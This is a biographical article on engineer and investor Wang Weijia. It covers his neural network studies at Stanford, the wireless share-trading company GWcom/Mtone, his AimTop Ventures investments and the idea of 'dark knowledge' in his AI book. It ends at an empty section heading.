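# Wang Weijia: engineer, mobile internet entrepreneur, investor and author on AI

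## Education and early engineering work

Wang Weijia (王维嘉), who goes by Victor Wang in English, is an engineer, entrepreneur and investor who has worked in both Silicon Valley and China. Wang did doctoral research on neural networks at Stanford University when the field was small and marginal, then spent some two decades in wireless data and investing while neural networks became the basis of modern AI. Wang later returned to the subject with *The Dark Knowledge*, a Chinese-language book on artificial intelligence for general readers. There is little public information about what Wang's early training consisted of, so its importance is hard to judge.

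English-language sources use both Weijia Wang and Victor Wang, and the two names can be connected through Mtone Wireless. Zonebourse's *Victor Wang*, an entry in a French business database, lists Victor Wang as the founder of Mtone, while the company description on the same page names Weijia Wang as one of three founders, with Peng Qiao and Jing Liu. Mtone is the later name of GWcom, the wireless data company that Wang co-founded in 1994. The Victor Wang of the venture firm HOF Capital, who also invests in start-ups, is a different person.

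The 21st Century China Center's *Victor Wang*, a one-paragraph biography from a research centre at the University of California San Diego, is the main source for Wang's education. It lists bachelor's and master's degrees from the University of Science and Technology of China, without subjects, and a Stanford PhD in electrical engineering, during which Wang researched neural networks. The business database Zonebourse also lists a Stanford doctorate, without field or year. This is weak confirmation, because such databases often take these details from what companies publish about their own directors, and Wang may be the original source for both entries.

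Neither entry gives the year of the doctorate, the thesis title, the adviser's name or any paper that came out of the research. These details are usually on record for a thesis. For example, the library record for Yamamura's *Neural network control and an optoelectronic implementation* (1992), a doctoral thesis in electrical engineering at the California Institute of Technology, lists the adviser and committee and includes an abstract. Short biographies seldom name a thesis, so the omission is no reason to doubt Wang's degree. But it leaves his expertise unclear, because "research on neural networks" could mean developing a new training method, designing a circuit or applying someone else's method.

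The dates of Wang's time at Stanford also have to be inferred. GWcom began in 1994, and the San Diego biography lists jobs in several branches of engineering before it mentions the company. If those jobs followed the doctorate, Wang was probably at Stanford at some point in the 1980s, perhaps into the early 1990s. The exact years would be useful because the reputation of neural networks changed sharply in the middle of that period.

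### What a neural network does

A neural network is a program that computes with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. The smallest useful case has two inputs and two weights.

Suppose a program has to learn how a taxi company calculates fares. The company charges 2 dollars per kilometre plus 50 cents per minute, but the program has only a record of the distance, time and fare for past trips. It starts with arbitrary weights, say 1 for distance and 1 for time.

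The first trip on record is 3 kilometres in 4 minutes, and the fare was 8 dollars. The program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. The error is the true fare minus the guess, which is 1. The program now corrects each weight by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight + rate × error × input

The rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. With a rate of 0.02, the distance weight goes up by 0.02 × 1 × 3 = 0.06, and the time weight by 0.02 × 1 × 4 = 0.08. For the same trip, the program would now guess 3 × 1.06 + 4 × 1.08 = 7.50, so one correction has halved the error.

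It has also moved the time weight the wrong way, from 1 to 1.08, when the right value is 0.5. The rule adjusts both weights because a single trip cannot show which one was wrong. Other trips correct the error. For example, a 1-kilometre ride in heavy traffic lasts 6 minutes and costs 5 dollars, but the program's guess is 7.54, which is far too high. Because the time input is the larger one, the time weight takes most of the correction and drops to about 0.78. After enough trips of different kinds, the weights settle at 2 and 0.5, which match the tariff even though the program was never given it.

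A program that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot learn many simple rules. For example, no choice of weights works for a lamp that lights when exactly one of its two switches is up. The program adds the weights of the switches that are up and lights the lamp if the total exceeds the threshold. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either switch alone should light the lamp. The threshold must also be at least zero, because the total is zero when both switches are down and the lamp should stay dark. The two weights together then exceed the threshold too, so the program wrongly lights the lamp when both switches are up.

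The solution is to put a layer of such units between the inputs and the output, each with its own weights and each passing its sum through a curve or a threshold before sending it on. One middle unit can then detect "at least one switch up" and another "both up", and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Training is difficult because the examples include the correct output but not what the middle units should have done. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and calculates how much a small change in each earlier weight would have reduced it. Every weight in the network then gets its own correction, much as in the taxi example.

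### Neural networks in Wang's student years

Stanford had a long history of research on neural networks. Around 1960, Bernard Widrow, a professor of electrical engineering there, and the student Ted Hoff devised the correction rule used in the taxi example. Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers that Learn* (2026) traces Widrow's interest to the summer of 1956, when Widrow, then 26, drove from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to a workshop at Dartmouth College on machines that could think. Widrow then spent three years on the MIT faculty and half a century at Stanford. In the 1980s, few places were better for a doctoral student in electrical engineering who wanted to work on neural networks. Wang shared Widrow's department and topic, but neither the San Diego biography nor the Zonebourse entry mentions Widrow, so it is unclear whether Widrow was Wang's adviser.

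Elsewhere, neural network research had a poor reputation for much of that time. *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a press article on the early career of Yann LeCun, later one of the best-known researchers in AI. According to the article, neural networks were then "practically a dead field" and scientists treated the subject as taboo. Early versions had disappointed, and the lamp problem is a small example of why. LeCun had to look for others who still worked on neural networks, and found Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University.

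That description fits the first half of the 1980s much better than the second. After backpropagation became widely known in 1986, funding and students returned to the field, and by the end of the decade it had its own large conferences and journals. Without a date for Wang's doctorate, it is unclear whether he chose neural networks while most computer scientists still doubted them or after the revival had begun.

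Neural networks appealed to engineers, whatever computer scientists thought of them. *Neural-network algorithms and architectures for pattern classification*, a doctoral dissertation, places the field among applied mathematics, physics, neurobiology, computer science, information, control, parallel processing and VLSI (putting very many transistors on one chip). It lists speech and image recognition among the applications. Yamamura worked on networks for control and on building a network out of optical and electronic parts. Designing hardware made sense at the time because ordinary computers were slow, and a network in which many units do the same simple sum at once seemed to need its own machine. An electrical engineering department was then the natural place to study neural networks, though this may seem odd to today's readers, who know them as software from a few very large companies.

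The networks were tiny by present standards. At Stanford in 1989, Derrick Nguyen and Widrow trained a network of 26 units to back a simulated truck and trailer up to a loading dock by steering alone. In the same year, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, which was among the most impressive results of the period. That network had just under 10,000 adjustable weights and took about three days to train on a workstation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, roughly eighteen million times as many.

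Wang could have brought an understanding of the basic mechanism of neural networks from Stanford to a book on AI. That mechanism has not changed much. A modern network still computes weighted sums, measures an error and corrects its weights by backpropagation, so someone who understood this around 1990 has a real advantage over a writer new to the subject. But a student then could not have learned how networks behave when they are millions of times larger. That became clear only in the 2010s and afterwards, when, according to the San Diego biography, Wang was working as an investor. Anything Wang knows about it comes from later reading and contact with companies, and the doctorate is not evidence for or against that knowledge.

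### The jobs before 1994

Between Stanford and GWcom, Wang worked on semiconductors, fibre optics and mobile data networks at various American technology companies, according to the 21st Century China Center. The center does not give the employers, his job titles, the dates or the order of the jobs. Zonebourse lists only Mtone companies among his former posts. It is therefore unclear whether Wang was a junior engineer at the American firms or ran a project.

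The fields are at least plausible for Wang. All three belong to electrical engineering, and the last two involve sending data, by light through glass or by radio. They are also related to neural networks. Widrow and Hoff's correction rule had its first major practical success in telecommunications. Each telephone line distorts signals differently, so the modem at the receiving end has to learn how to undo the distortion. It compares its output with a known signal and uses the error to adjust a row of weights, as in the taxi example but thousands of times a second. Engineers of the time called this adaptive filtering, and it was a respectable subject even in years when neural networks were not. A graduate who knew one could pick up the other quickly. It is only a guess that Wang took this route, but it would explain why a neural network researcher ended up in data networks.

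There was also a practical reason for leaving. Around 1990 few companies had a product with a neural network in it, while data communication was a growing industry, and mobile data was its newest part. American mobile data networks in the early 1990s sent short messages by radio to portable terminals at a few thousand bits per second, mainly for users such as repair crews and delivery firms. Few people had experience with these systems. Of the three fields in the biography, only mobile data leads directly to GWcom.

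### The biography as evidence

Almost everything above about Wang's training rests on one paragraph, a short biography of the kind that universities and conferences publish about their speakers and associates. The person described usually supplies the text, and the host may shorten it but hardly ever investigates it. Such a biography is still decent evidence for a degree from a named university, because the university keeps records, former classmates can object, and it would be embarrassing to have a false doctorate exposed on a university's own website. Wang's three degrees are credible for these reasons, and so is the general subject of the research, though there is somewhat less to support it.

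The 21st Century China Center also credits Wang with twelve United States patents in mobile internet and wearable computing. *Weijia Wang*, a page on the inventor-ranking website Patent Leaderboard, lists two, both from 2004. One, with Raymond Chin and Arlin Torbett as co-inventors, concerns unequal data rates and power in wireless communication. The other, with Nhan Nguyen, is for a personal data terminal that receives wide-area broadcasts and can also send and receive data within a local area. The site credits one of the two to GWcom, and the subject matter fits Wang's company well.

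The page lists two patents rather than the twelve Wang claims, but it covers only 2004, and the site is unreliable for counting patents. It gives the inventor's location as "Shandong, CA", which joins a Chinese province to what looks like the abbreviation for California. A broader listing on Patent Leaderboard groups the same two patents with a detergent box, a method for steadying crane ropes and a process for making an industrial chemical, which are evidently the work of other people. A proper count would need the patent office's own records, using co-inventors and employers to tell apart each Weijia Wang and Victor Wang. For now, the evidence supports at least two patents in mobile data, and only Wang's own account supports the figure of twelve and the claim about wearable computing.

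The biography gives little support for its most impressive claims. According to it, Wang built the first network anywhere for hand-held internet devices and was also the first in the world to set up mobile networks for trading shares. To check the stock-trading claim, a reader would need to know whether a network counted if customers could only receive prices and not send orders, when the service opened, and what rivals in other countries offered at the time. The biography includes none of these details. It also credits Wang alone with networks that a company built, and Zonebourse names three founders of that company. Newspaper reports and company announcements from the 1990s are better evidence than a biography written decades later, because they are dated and their writers did not yet know how things would turn out.

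## GWcom and Mtone Wireless, 1994 to the mid-2000s

GWcom started in Silicon Valley in 1994, but there is little record of its first few years. The best early account is Thompson (2000), *China seen as fertile ground for boom in wireless communications*, a report for the news agency Bridge News that quoted Wang as the company's president and described a business trying to do nearly everything itself. GWcom had designed its own PDA, the Voyager. It was building PLANET, a radio network to connect such devices, and it ran the portal that gave users news, shopping and share trading.

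By March 2000 the company had put about $30 million into infrastructure. Its backers were Intel, the publishing and investment group IDG, and New World Infrastructure of Hong Kong. PLANET worked in only two mainland cities, Shanghai and Shenzhen, the two with stock exchanges. The exchanges probably influenced the choice, because active share traders had an obvious reason to pay for a mobile data service.

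The Chinese government had also allocated a special radio frequency to the project. Charles Peza, who ran Asian telecoms research at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, told Thompson that such an allocation was hard to get because the government granted frequencies only to technology that looked useful and likely to spread. Peza expected the state-owned phone operators to adopt technology from firms like GWcom. GWcom later moved its business onto the operators' networks.

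### Trading shares by radio

Time's *Handheld Combat* opens with a GWcom customer, Gao Yanhong of Shanghai, trading "B" shares from the back of a taxi. Gao used a GWcom PDA and sometimes slipped out of sales meetings to check an alert. The PDA sold for $240, which was then more than three months' income for the average Chinese city dweller. B shares are shares in Chinese companies that investors buy with foreign currency. Until February 2001 the government reserved them for foreigners, so the scene probably dates from that year or later.

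The details of GWcom's software are unclear, but an order from any wireless PDA had to go through much the same steps. To buy 1,000 shares trading at $0.85, the user enters the company's stock code, which the PDA sends by radio to the nearest base station. From there it goes by cable to the service's computers, which look up the latest price and send it back. The user then fills in an order form with the code, the number of shares, the highest acceptable price, an account number and a password.

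The service passes this order to the user's broker and takes no part in the trade. The broker checks the password, makes sure the account holds $850 plus fees, and sends the order to the stock exchange. A computer there matches it with an offer to sell at $0.85 or less, and the confirmation returns to the PDA by the same route. For an alert like Gao's, the user sets a price, and the service sends a message when the share reaches it.

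This suited the slow radio networks of the 1990s because the messages were short. An order is about 100 characters, or 800 bits, and takes a sixth of a second to send at 4,800 bits per second.

Sending from the PDA was harder than receiving, because a small battery cannot match a base station's power. Wang's 2004 patent on unequal data rates and power is about this kind of imbalance. The underlying physics is simple. A receiver needs a certain amount of energy for each bit, and that energy is the transmitter's power divided by its data rate:

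energy per bit = power ÷ data rate

A base station that transmits at 50 watts and 10,000 bits per second puts 0.005 joules into each bit. A PDA transmitting at 1 watt can match that only by slowing to 200 bits per second, and the order then takes four seconds to send. The real gap is smaller because the base station has a better antenna and a more sensitive receiver. Unequal rates are not a serious problem for a share trader, who receives a lot of prices and news but sends only a few short orders.

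### The claims to be first

The company's claim to the first mobile share trading was much the same as the one in Wang's profile at the 21st Century China Center. In a talk at Stanford, *China's Wireless Value Added Services Industry*, Chin (2005) listed the "first wireless stock trading worldwide" under a 1998 launch with the state phone company China Telecom. Raymond Chin was then the company's chairman, so the two claims probably have the same origin.

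The claim only makes sense for orders sent as data, because anyone with a mobile phone could ring a broker in the 1980s. It also can't cover share prices, because wireless price services are older. In February 1995 the Californian company RadioMail (1995) announced RadioQuotes, a service that cost $9.95 a month on top of a RadioMail subscription. Subscribers could request up to 100 quotes a day on a notebook or palmtop computer and get a message when a share hit a price they had set. The announcement doesn't mention a way to place orders.

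According to RCR Wireless News' *Financial Applications Could Be Gateway to Messaging Market Growth* (1999), the American broker Fidelity Investments began sending account balances and share alerts to customers' pagers in January 1999, for $50 a month. About 400 active traders signed up at the launch. They could not yet trade through the service, but Fidelity was about to add this. A smaller broker, R.J. Forbes Group, already let its customers buy and sell shares, options and funds through a wireless system from w-Trade.

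The claim to a world first is possible but unproven. If GWcom's users could place orders in 1998, they were ahead of R.J. Forbes's customers, perhaps by only a few months. But the 1998 date comes from the company. Chin's slide lists information services and share trading under one launch, and trading may have come later. Thompson's report is independent evidence that GWcom offered trading by March 2000, about a year after R.J. Forbes. Brokers in other countries could also have been earlier than both.

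GWcom has a better case for being first in China. In July 2000, *WAP in China* (Gregson, 2000) reported that users of ordinary Chinese mobile phones could get share prices but not yet trade, and that trading would probably start that month. Finextra's *Singlee targets Chinese brokers for wireless trading*, from around the end of 2000, covers two firms that had just agreed to market a phone trading system to brokers. In December 2003, China Daily's *China Unicom, Galaxy launch wireless service* (2003) still treated share trading by mobile phone as business news, reporting that China Unicom's customers could now download a program from the broker Galaxy Securities and trade with it. GWcom's PDA users could trade shares on their devices more than three years earlier.

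Wang's profile also claims the world's first network for hand-held mobile internet devices, which is much harder to defend than its other world first. By February 1995 RadioMail already offered internet email on Hewlett-Packard palmtops and Motorola's hand-held communicators. It used two existing radio networks and claimed to reach more than 92% of the urban business population of the United States. GWcom was then about a year old at most, and Chin dates its first commercial service to 1998. The profile's claim might still hold for a network built only for hand-held devices, but that would be a much smaller achievement than the profile suggests.

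### Wang's case for wireless

In the Bridge News interview, Wang argued that radio was a better basis for the internet than telephone lines, comparing radio to "a freeway" and telephone lines to "an unpaved road". He said fixed lines would become congested if they had to carry data as well as voice, because "their bandwidth is not expandable", whereas GWcom had "a clear radio spectrum with no congestion". Thompson went further in summarizing the argument, saying that a base station could handle an almost unlimited amount of data at once.

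This is wrong about radio, because everyone near a base station shares the same channel and each additional user leaves less for the others. For example, suppose 200 users share a channel that carries 19,200 bits per second. If they all send an 800-bit order at once, the channel can carry all the orders in about eight seconds. If they all open a 20-kilobyte web page, loading the pages takes 28 minutes. A user with a telephone line and a good modem of the period could load that page in about three seconds, because nobody else was on the same line. An operator can add radio capacity by getting more spectrum or building more base stations, but both cost money. GWcom's frequency was probably clear in 2000 because PLANET had so few users.

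Wang was also wrong about telephone lines. A call uses only about the lowest 4 kilohertz of a copper line's bandwidth, while broadband over the same line (DSL) uses more than 250 times as much. Phone companies in several countries were already selling DSL. Optical fibre can carry far more than copper, and Wang had worked on fibre optics before GWcom. As president of a wireless company, he had an interest in sharpening the contrast, which may be why his argument was so one-sided.

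The same article contained a better argument for wireless. China's fixed internet service was expensive, connections often dropped, and most people had neither a computer nor a modem. The country had 8.9 million internet users but 45 million mobile phones. A base station could serve a whole district without a cable to every home, and people were already paying for phones. On this reasoning Wang's conclusion was right, though the change took longer than the industry hoped. Gregson reported that Zhao Xiaofan, an official at China's Ministry of Information Industry, predicted in 2000 that most Chinese internet users would go online by phone by 2002, but phones did not overtake desktop computers until 2012.

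Wang's forecast for the phone market came true. He said it was "not unthinkable" that China would have more mobile subscribers than the United States had people, which meant roughly a sixfold increase. Figures from the research firm IDC, included in a prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's document site, HKEXnews, show 258 million subscribers in 2003 and an estimated 328 million in 2004. The US population was about 293 million in 2004, so China passed it roughly four years after Wang spoke. Wang also expected China to become the world's largest wireless market, and it overtook the United States in subscribers in 2001. His forecasts were not unusual. Ted Dean of the Beijing consultancy BDA China agreed with him in the same article, and China already had the third-largest mobile market in the world.

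Wang's hopes for GWcom itself were less realistic. He wanted PLANET in China's ten largest cities by the end of 2000 and in most provincial capitals by 2001. It is unclear how far the network got, but ten cities in nine months seems unlikely, since GWcom had spent $30 million and covered only two. At that rate, ten would have cost $150 million, although some of the first $30 million surely went into development that GWcom would not have had to repeat. The timing was also bad, because the technology-heavy Nasdaq had peaked ten days before the interview and funding for unprofitable internet companies soon became scarce.

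### From PDAs to ordinary phones

The growth in mobile phones that Wang predicted was bad for the Voyager, because people who already carried a phone had little reason to buy a second device that cost $240 and worked in a few cities. But phones were not yet a good market for data services either. Gregson counted only about 2,000 users of WAP, the standard for simple web pages on phones, among 60 million mobile subscribers. WAP was free during a trial period, but it was slow and offered little beyond weather, share prices and ticket booking. In one survey, only 1% of people said they would pay more than $12 a month for it. A China Mobile vice president nonetheless expected 800,000 WAP users by the end of the year, a 400-fold increase in six months.

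GWcom was already trying other approaches by then. In the same article, Gregson reported an agreement between GWcom and the Chinese company Suntek to let people use mobile phones to listen to email, answer it by voice and shop with spoken commands. The service needed neither a PDA nor PLANET. The next sign of a change came in April 2001, when Intel (2001) published a list of Asian companies that supported its design for wireless devices. Intel listed GWcom as an application developer, and companies such as Legend and Konka as device manufacturers. The categories are rough, but Intel was an investor in GWcom and should have known what the company did.

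Around that time China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, gave companies like GWcom a much easier way to make money. *Trouble for wireless SP* (2007), a blog post on the industry, describes how China Mobile opened a platform called Monternet, modeled on the Japanese service i-mode, to outside firms in the first half of 2001. The firms supplied ringtones, pictures or news, and China Mobile charged customers through its own billing system, kept 15% and passed on the rest. This removed a serious obstacle, because few Chinese consumers had credit cards and a small company could hardly bill millions of customers for a few yuan each. Firms no longer had to build a network or sell a device, and anyone whose phone could receive text messages was a possible customer.

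Wang's reasons for the change are unclear, but these costs probably explain most of it. The company changed its name twice, first to ByAir and then to Mtone Wireless, which it was using by December 2003.

By November 2005, little was left of the original plan, and share trading was part of the company's past. Chin told the Stanford audience that Mtone had about 400 staff across China and focused on music, sports and games. It sold a cartoon character, Xiao Xin, first by text message and later as picture messages and on WAP pages. It also offered phone karaoke, a fantasy basketball league based on the NBA, and an online game called San Jie, which came preloaded on a Nokia phone.

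China had 340 million mobile phone users by then, and Chin estimated the market for wireless value-added services at more than $750 million a year. Most of that revenue still came from text messages and ringtones, the simplest technology on offer. Chin told companies in the business to watch the cost of recruiting each customer and to hire people with consumer marketing experience. GWcom had started with radio engineering, but by 2005 Mtone's success depended much more on marketing and entertainment.

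### Dependence on the carriers

Using another company's network was cheap, but it gave that company a great deal of power over Mtone. Mtone Wireless' *Monternet SMS Service Products Cooperation Agreement*, a contract with China Mobile's Jiangsu branch that probably dates from 2003, let Mtone propose a price for each service, but the carrier had to approve it and could change it later. Most services could cost no more than 2 yuan per message or 30 yuan (then about $3.60) a month. With the 15% commission from the blog post, Mtone would have kept at most 25.50 yuan a month from such a subscription.

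If Mtone was slow to process a cancellation and the customer complained, the carrier could deduct 50 yuan, nearly two months of that maximum income. After more than five such complaints, it could withhold the month's payment or end the contract. It could also drop Mtone for falling 10% behind in its monthly evaluations three times in a row, and would then normally refuse a new application for two years. For six months after launching a service, Mtone could not offer a similar one through a rival operator in the province. The carrier was free to advertise only the Monternet brand, so customers might never learn who had made the service.

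GWcom could have set its own prices and dealt with its customers directly on PLANET. Mtone gave this up to reach far more people, and the arrangement worked well for the whole industry for a few years. In 2006 China Mobile tightened its rules on subscriptions, and revenue fell sharply at several of Mtone's competitors.

Mtone also had to work around China's limits on foreign ownership. A foreign-owned company could not simply get a licence to run an internet information service, so Mtone used two companies in Shanghai. Mtone Wireless' *Domain Name License Agreement* (2003) is the contract under which the foreign-owned company rented web addresses it held the rights to to a Chinese company that had the licence and ran the service. The foreign-owned company could end the deal on 30 days' notice, and only it could waive the fee. Contracts like this gave foreign investors some control over a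 business they could not legally own, and many Chinese internet companies used them before selling shares in the United States.

### The planned share sale and Wang's departure

Mtone tried to do the same in 2004. The South China Morning Post's *Internet firm seeks spot on Nasdaq* reported that Mtone had filed to raise $55 million, with Merrill Lynch as the lead bank. RCR Wireless News' *Navteq files for $500M IPO* also mentions the filing. The Jiangsu contract is one of the documents Mtone gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

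Mtone's planned share sale came slightly too late. Its rival Linktone had gone public in early March with a strong debut, according to RCR Wireless News' *Chinese content firm has strong IPO on Nasdaq* (2004). By the time the South China Morning Post covered Mtone's plans, Linktone's shares had fallen 28% and those of Tom Online, another rival, had fallen 20%. Frank Au, a managing director at Latitude Capital Group, told the newspaper that each new listing raised the bar for the next company. The sale probably never went ahead. Chin's slides from the following year introduce Mtone without mentioning a stock listing, which a chairman would be unlikely to leave out.

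It is also unclear what happened to Mtone after 2005 and when Wang left. Wang was president in March 2000, and Chin was chairman by November 2005. Chin and Wang had worked together for some time, since they are co-inventors on the patent about unequal data rates. But Chin's title does not show that Wang had left, because a company can have both a chairman and a president. The 2004 prospectus is the best place to look, because American rules require a company that sells shares to the public to name its directors and senior managers, describe their recent careers and list its largest shareholders. The prospectus should therefore give Wang's position at the time and any large stake he held.

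## Venture investing, AAMA and the book on AI

By 2016 Wang was investing in other people's companies. He founded and manages AimTop Ventures, a firm in Cupertino, California, that invests in early-stage technology companies. *AimTop Ventures*, an entry in the Altss investor database, lists Weijia (Victor) Wang and Jing Liu as the firm's leaders and both as Stanford-trained. Zonebourse also lists a Jing Liu among Mtone's three founders, so the two had probably built a company together before.

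Altss and Teaserclub's *AimTop Ventures* both give 2016 as the founding year, but the two databases are unlikely to be independent. Both describe AimTop's targets as "technology application companies", as does Pipeseed's *Aimtop Ventures*, and all three probably took the phrase from the firm itself. The phrase seems to mean companies that bring a technology into an established industry, such as trucking or drug discovery.

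Teaserclub lists AimTop as a 2015 investor in CloudMedx, a company that analyses health records, although AimTop was reportedly founded in 2016. Wang or Liu may have invested personally and moved the shares into the firm later, or the database may have the wrong year.

### AimTop's investments

Teaserclub lists 14 deals and Pipeseed lists 16. The whole difference may come from MetaTrust Labs, a Singapore company that checks blockchain software for security flaws, which has two entries on Pipeseed and none on Teaserclub. Both entries show a $10 million round and are dated less than five months apart, so they may be the same round entered twice.

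According to Pipeseed's percentages, eleven of the 16 deals were seed rounds, in which a company raises its first substantial money from outside investors, and three were Series A rounds, the usual next step. AimTop led only one deal. A lead investor negotiates the terms, which the other investors accept, and usually puts in the most money. The databases list the total from all investors, such as $8.3 million for the robot-barista company Artly Coffee, and AimTop's contribution is unclear in every case.

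A small stake bought in a seed round can be worth a lot. Suppose an investor pays $500,000 for 2.5% of a start-up. The company later raises money twice, each time issuing new shares that make up 20% of the total, so the investor's stake shrinks to 2.5% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6%. If a larger company then buys the start-up for $300 million, the investor receives $4.8 million, nearly ten times the investment. Most seed investments return much less, and many return nothing, so a fund with about 14 companies depends on one or two sales of this kind.

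AimTop invested in at least one company that later sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Teaserclub, it invested in Oculii, an Ohio maker of radar sensors and software, in 2017. In October 2021 the chip company Ambarella agreed to buy Oculii for $307.5 million in cash. AimTop probably made a good profit if it still held its shares, but outsiders can't calculate how much without knowing the size of its stake.

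Oculii worked on making car radar better at telling nearby objects apart, a problem close to Wang's earlier career in radio. A radar can separate two objects only if the angle between them is larger than roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long. With an antenna 8 centimetres wide, the smallest angle is 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05 radians, which is 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At that distance, two cars in neighbouring lanes look like one. Separating objects half a metre apart would require an antenna 80 centimetres wide, which is awkward on a car. Oculii's software varies the transmitted signal and combines the echoes so that a small antenna performs like a larger one. Teaserclub describes the software as AI, but it is unclear how much of it is a neural network.

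Atomwise, a drug discovery company in San Francisco, is a much clearer case. Its neural network, AtomNet, predicts whether a small molecule will bind to a particular protein, which is how most drugs work. It represents the molecule and the relevant part of the protein as a three-dimensional grid of atoms. It learned from laboratory measurements of which molecules bind to which proteins. Chemists can use it to rank millions of candidates and then test only the top few dozen in the laboratory.

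Teaserclub dates AimTop's investment to a Series A round in 2017, while Atomwise announced a $45 million Series A in March 2018. Teaserclub may list the date of an earlier payment in the same round. Atomwise raised another $123 million in 2020. In 2024 it published results for 318 proteins, and AtomNet had found molecules that worked in laboratory tests for 235 of them. This is a good result for the method, but most such molecules never become drugs.

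FedML, later renamed TensorOpera, sells software for training and running neural networks. Its original speciality was federated learning, which lets several organisations train one network without sharing their data. Suppose two hospitals start with the same network and each trains it on its own patients. One has 100 records and ends with a value of 1.8 for a certain weight, while the other has 300 records and ends with 2.2. They send only the weights to a central computer, which averages them according to the number of records:

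new weight = (100 × 1.8 + 300 × 2.2) ÷ 400 = 2.1

Both hospitals then continue training from 2.1, and the process repeats many times. The records never leave the hospitals, but an attacker can sometimes work out details of them from the weights, so the method needs further protection.

Pipeseed lists this company as two, with $6 million for FedML in March 2023 and $13.2 million for TensorOpera in June. FedML announced $11.5 million that July. These amounts probably overlap, so adding them up would overstate what the company raised. AimTop also joined a $3.5 million round in December 2024 for ChainOpera, which shares founders with FedML and combines AI with a blockchain. In the autumn of 2025, ChainOpera issued a digital token that rose steeply and then lost most of its value within weeks.

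Teaserclub mentions AI in its descriptions of eight of the 14 deals, and three of those eight are FedML, TensorOpera and ChainOpera. The rest of the list includes a marketplace for truckers, a battery materials company and an acne treatment that uses viruses to kill skin bacteria. AimTop seems to have been a general technology investor with a strong interest in AI.

Neither database shows a new deal between mid-2019 and September 2022, but databases often miss small investments, so AimTop may have been more active in that period than they show. Its emphasis also changed, as several of the later deals involve blockchains. Four of the firms that Pipeseed lists as frequent co-investors, ABCDE, LongHash Ventures, Hash Global and SNZ Holding, specialise in that field.

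### AAMA

The Asia America MultiTechnology Association (AAMA) names several of its former presidents but not Wang Weijia, so there is no confirmation that he held an office there or mentored founders. One of the presidents it names is Stan Wang, a different person, who led the Silicon Valley chapter in 2004 and the Beijing chapter in 2007.

The association dates from 1979 and is headquartered in Silicon Valley. Its Beijing chapter, known in Chinese as 亚杰商会, began in 2004 and has its own president. The association also has chapters in Shanghai, Seoul, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Beijing chapter is best known for the Entrepreneur Cradle Program, which has paired founders with experienced business people since 2006. By AAMA's count in 2025, more than 500 mentors had worked with over 800 entrepreneurs, and 66 companies had gone public.

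That is about one listed company for every twelve entrepreneurs, a very high rate for start-ups. But the program selects its members, and some may already have been running successful companies when they joined. AAMA also credits the program with more than 500 billion yuan of investment and financing, or about 600 million yuan per entrepreneur, though a few very large companies probably account for most of it. The figures are stronger evidence of the program's ability to attract good founders than of its mentoring making them successful.

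### Publication of *The Dark Knowledge*

In 2019, CITIC Press published Wang's book in China as 《暗知识:机器认知如何颠覆商业和社会》 ("Dark Knowledge: How Machine Cognition Will Disrupt Business and Society"). The 21st Century China Center describes it as a best-seller but gives no sales figures.

It is unclear what prompted Wang to write the book. His doctoral research gave him the background, and by 2019 he had spent several years looking at AI start-ups. The subject also had a large audience in China. AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind that relied on neural networks, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. AlphaGo made strong moves that professionals struggled to explain, so the matches are a likely prompt for a book about knowledge that machines have and people lack.

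Like Wang, Kai-Fu Lee was an investor with a research background who wrote for this audience. He had done doctoral research on speech recognition in the 1980s and later became a venture investor. In September 2018 AAMA held an event with him on his book *AI Superpowers*, which is mainly about competition between China and the United States, while Wang's central idea is about knowledge itself.

### Explicit, tacit and dark knowledge

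The easiest way to understand Wang's idea is to ask whether people can sense a piece of knowledge and whether they can put it into words. The examples here do not come from the book.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the knowledge is explicit. For example, anyone can watch water boil and write down that it boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. Textbooks, recipes and laws consist of explicit knowledge.

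The idea of tacit knowledge, which people can sense but cannot put into words, is much older than Wang's book. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist can feel when the bicycle is about to fall and knows how to prevent it, but may have no idea how this works, or a completely wrong one. Reading a description does not help a beginner much, so people learn to ride by practising.

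Dark knowledge is knowledge for which the answer to both questions is no. In 2018 researchers at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. Among other things, it learned to tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman. Given one of each, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for decades without knowing this was possible. They could not see the difference, and the network's weights contained no explanation of it.

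In the fourth combination, people can describe something they cannot sense. For example, engineers can calculate exactly how a radio wave behaves, although nobody can feel one. This knowledge is best counted as explicit because a person can write it down and teach it, so the second question matters more than the first.

The answer to the second question also depends on who is asked. A cyclist may not be able to explain how to stay upright, but a physicist can. To balance a lean, the cyclist has to steer into a curve of a certain radius:

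radius = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the angle of lean)

At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the turning radius is about 29 metres. At half the speed it is about 7 metres, so slow riders have to turn the handlebars much further. The cyclist has tacit knowledge of this relationship, which the physicist knows explicitly.

Dark knowledge has a similar problem, because there may be no sharp line between a network that people understand and one that they do not. A network's weights are ordinary numbers that a computer can print. In the taxi example, anyone could read the tariff from the two weights. Nobody can find the rule by reading millions of weights, but this is a difference of size.

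People can also recover some of what a network has learned. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind and other institutions extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and turned them into chess puzzles. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions and then did better on new puzzles of the same kind. At least some of the program's dark knowledge could therefore be taught, which makes Wang's category more convincing as a description of what people do not yet understand than as a permanent limit on what they can understand.

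### Hinton's earlier use of the term

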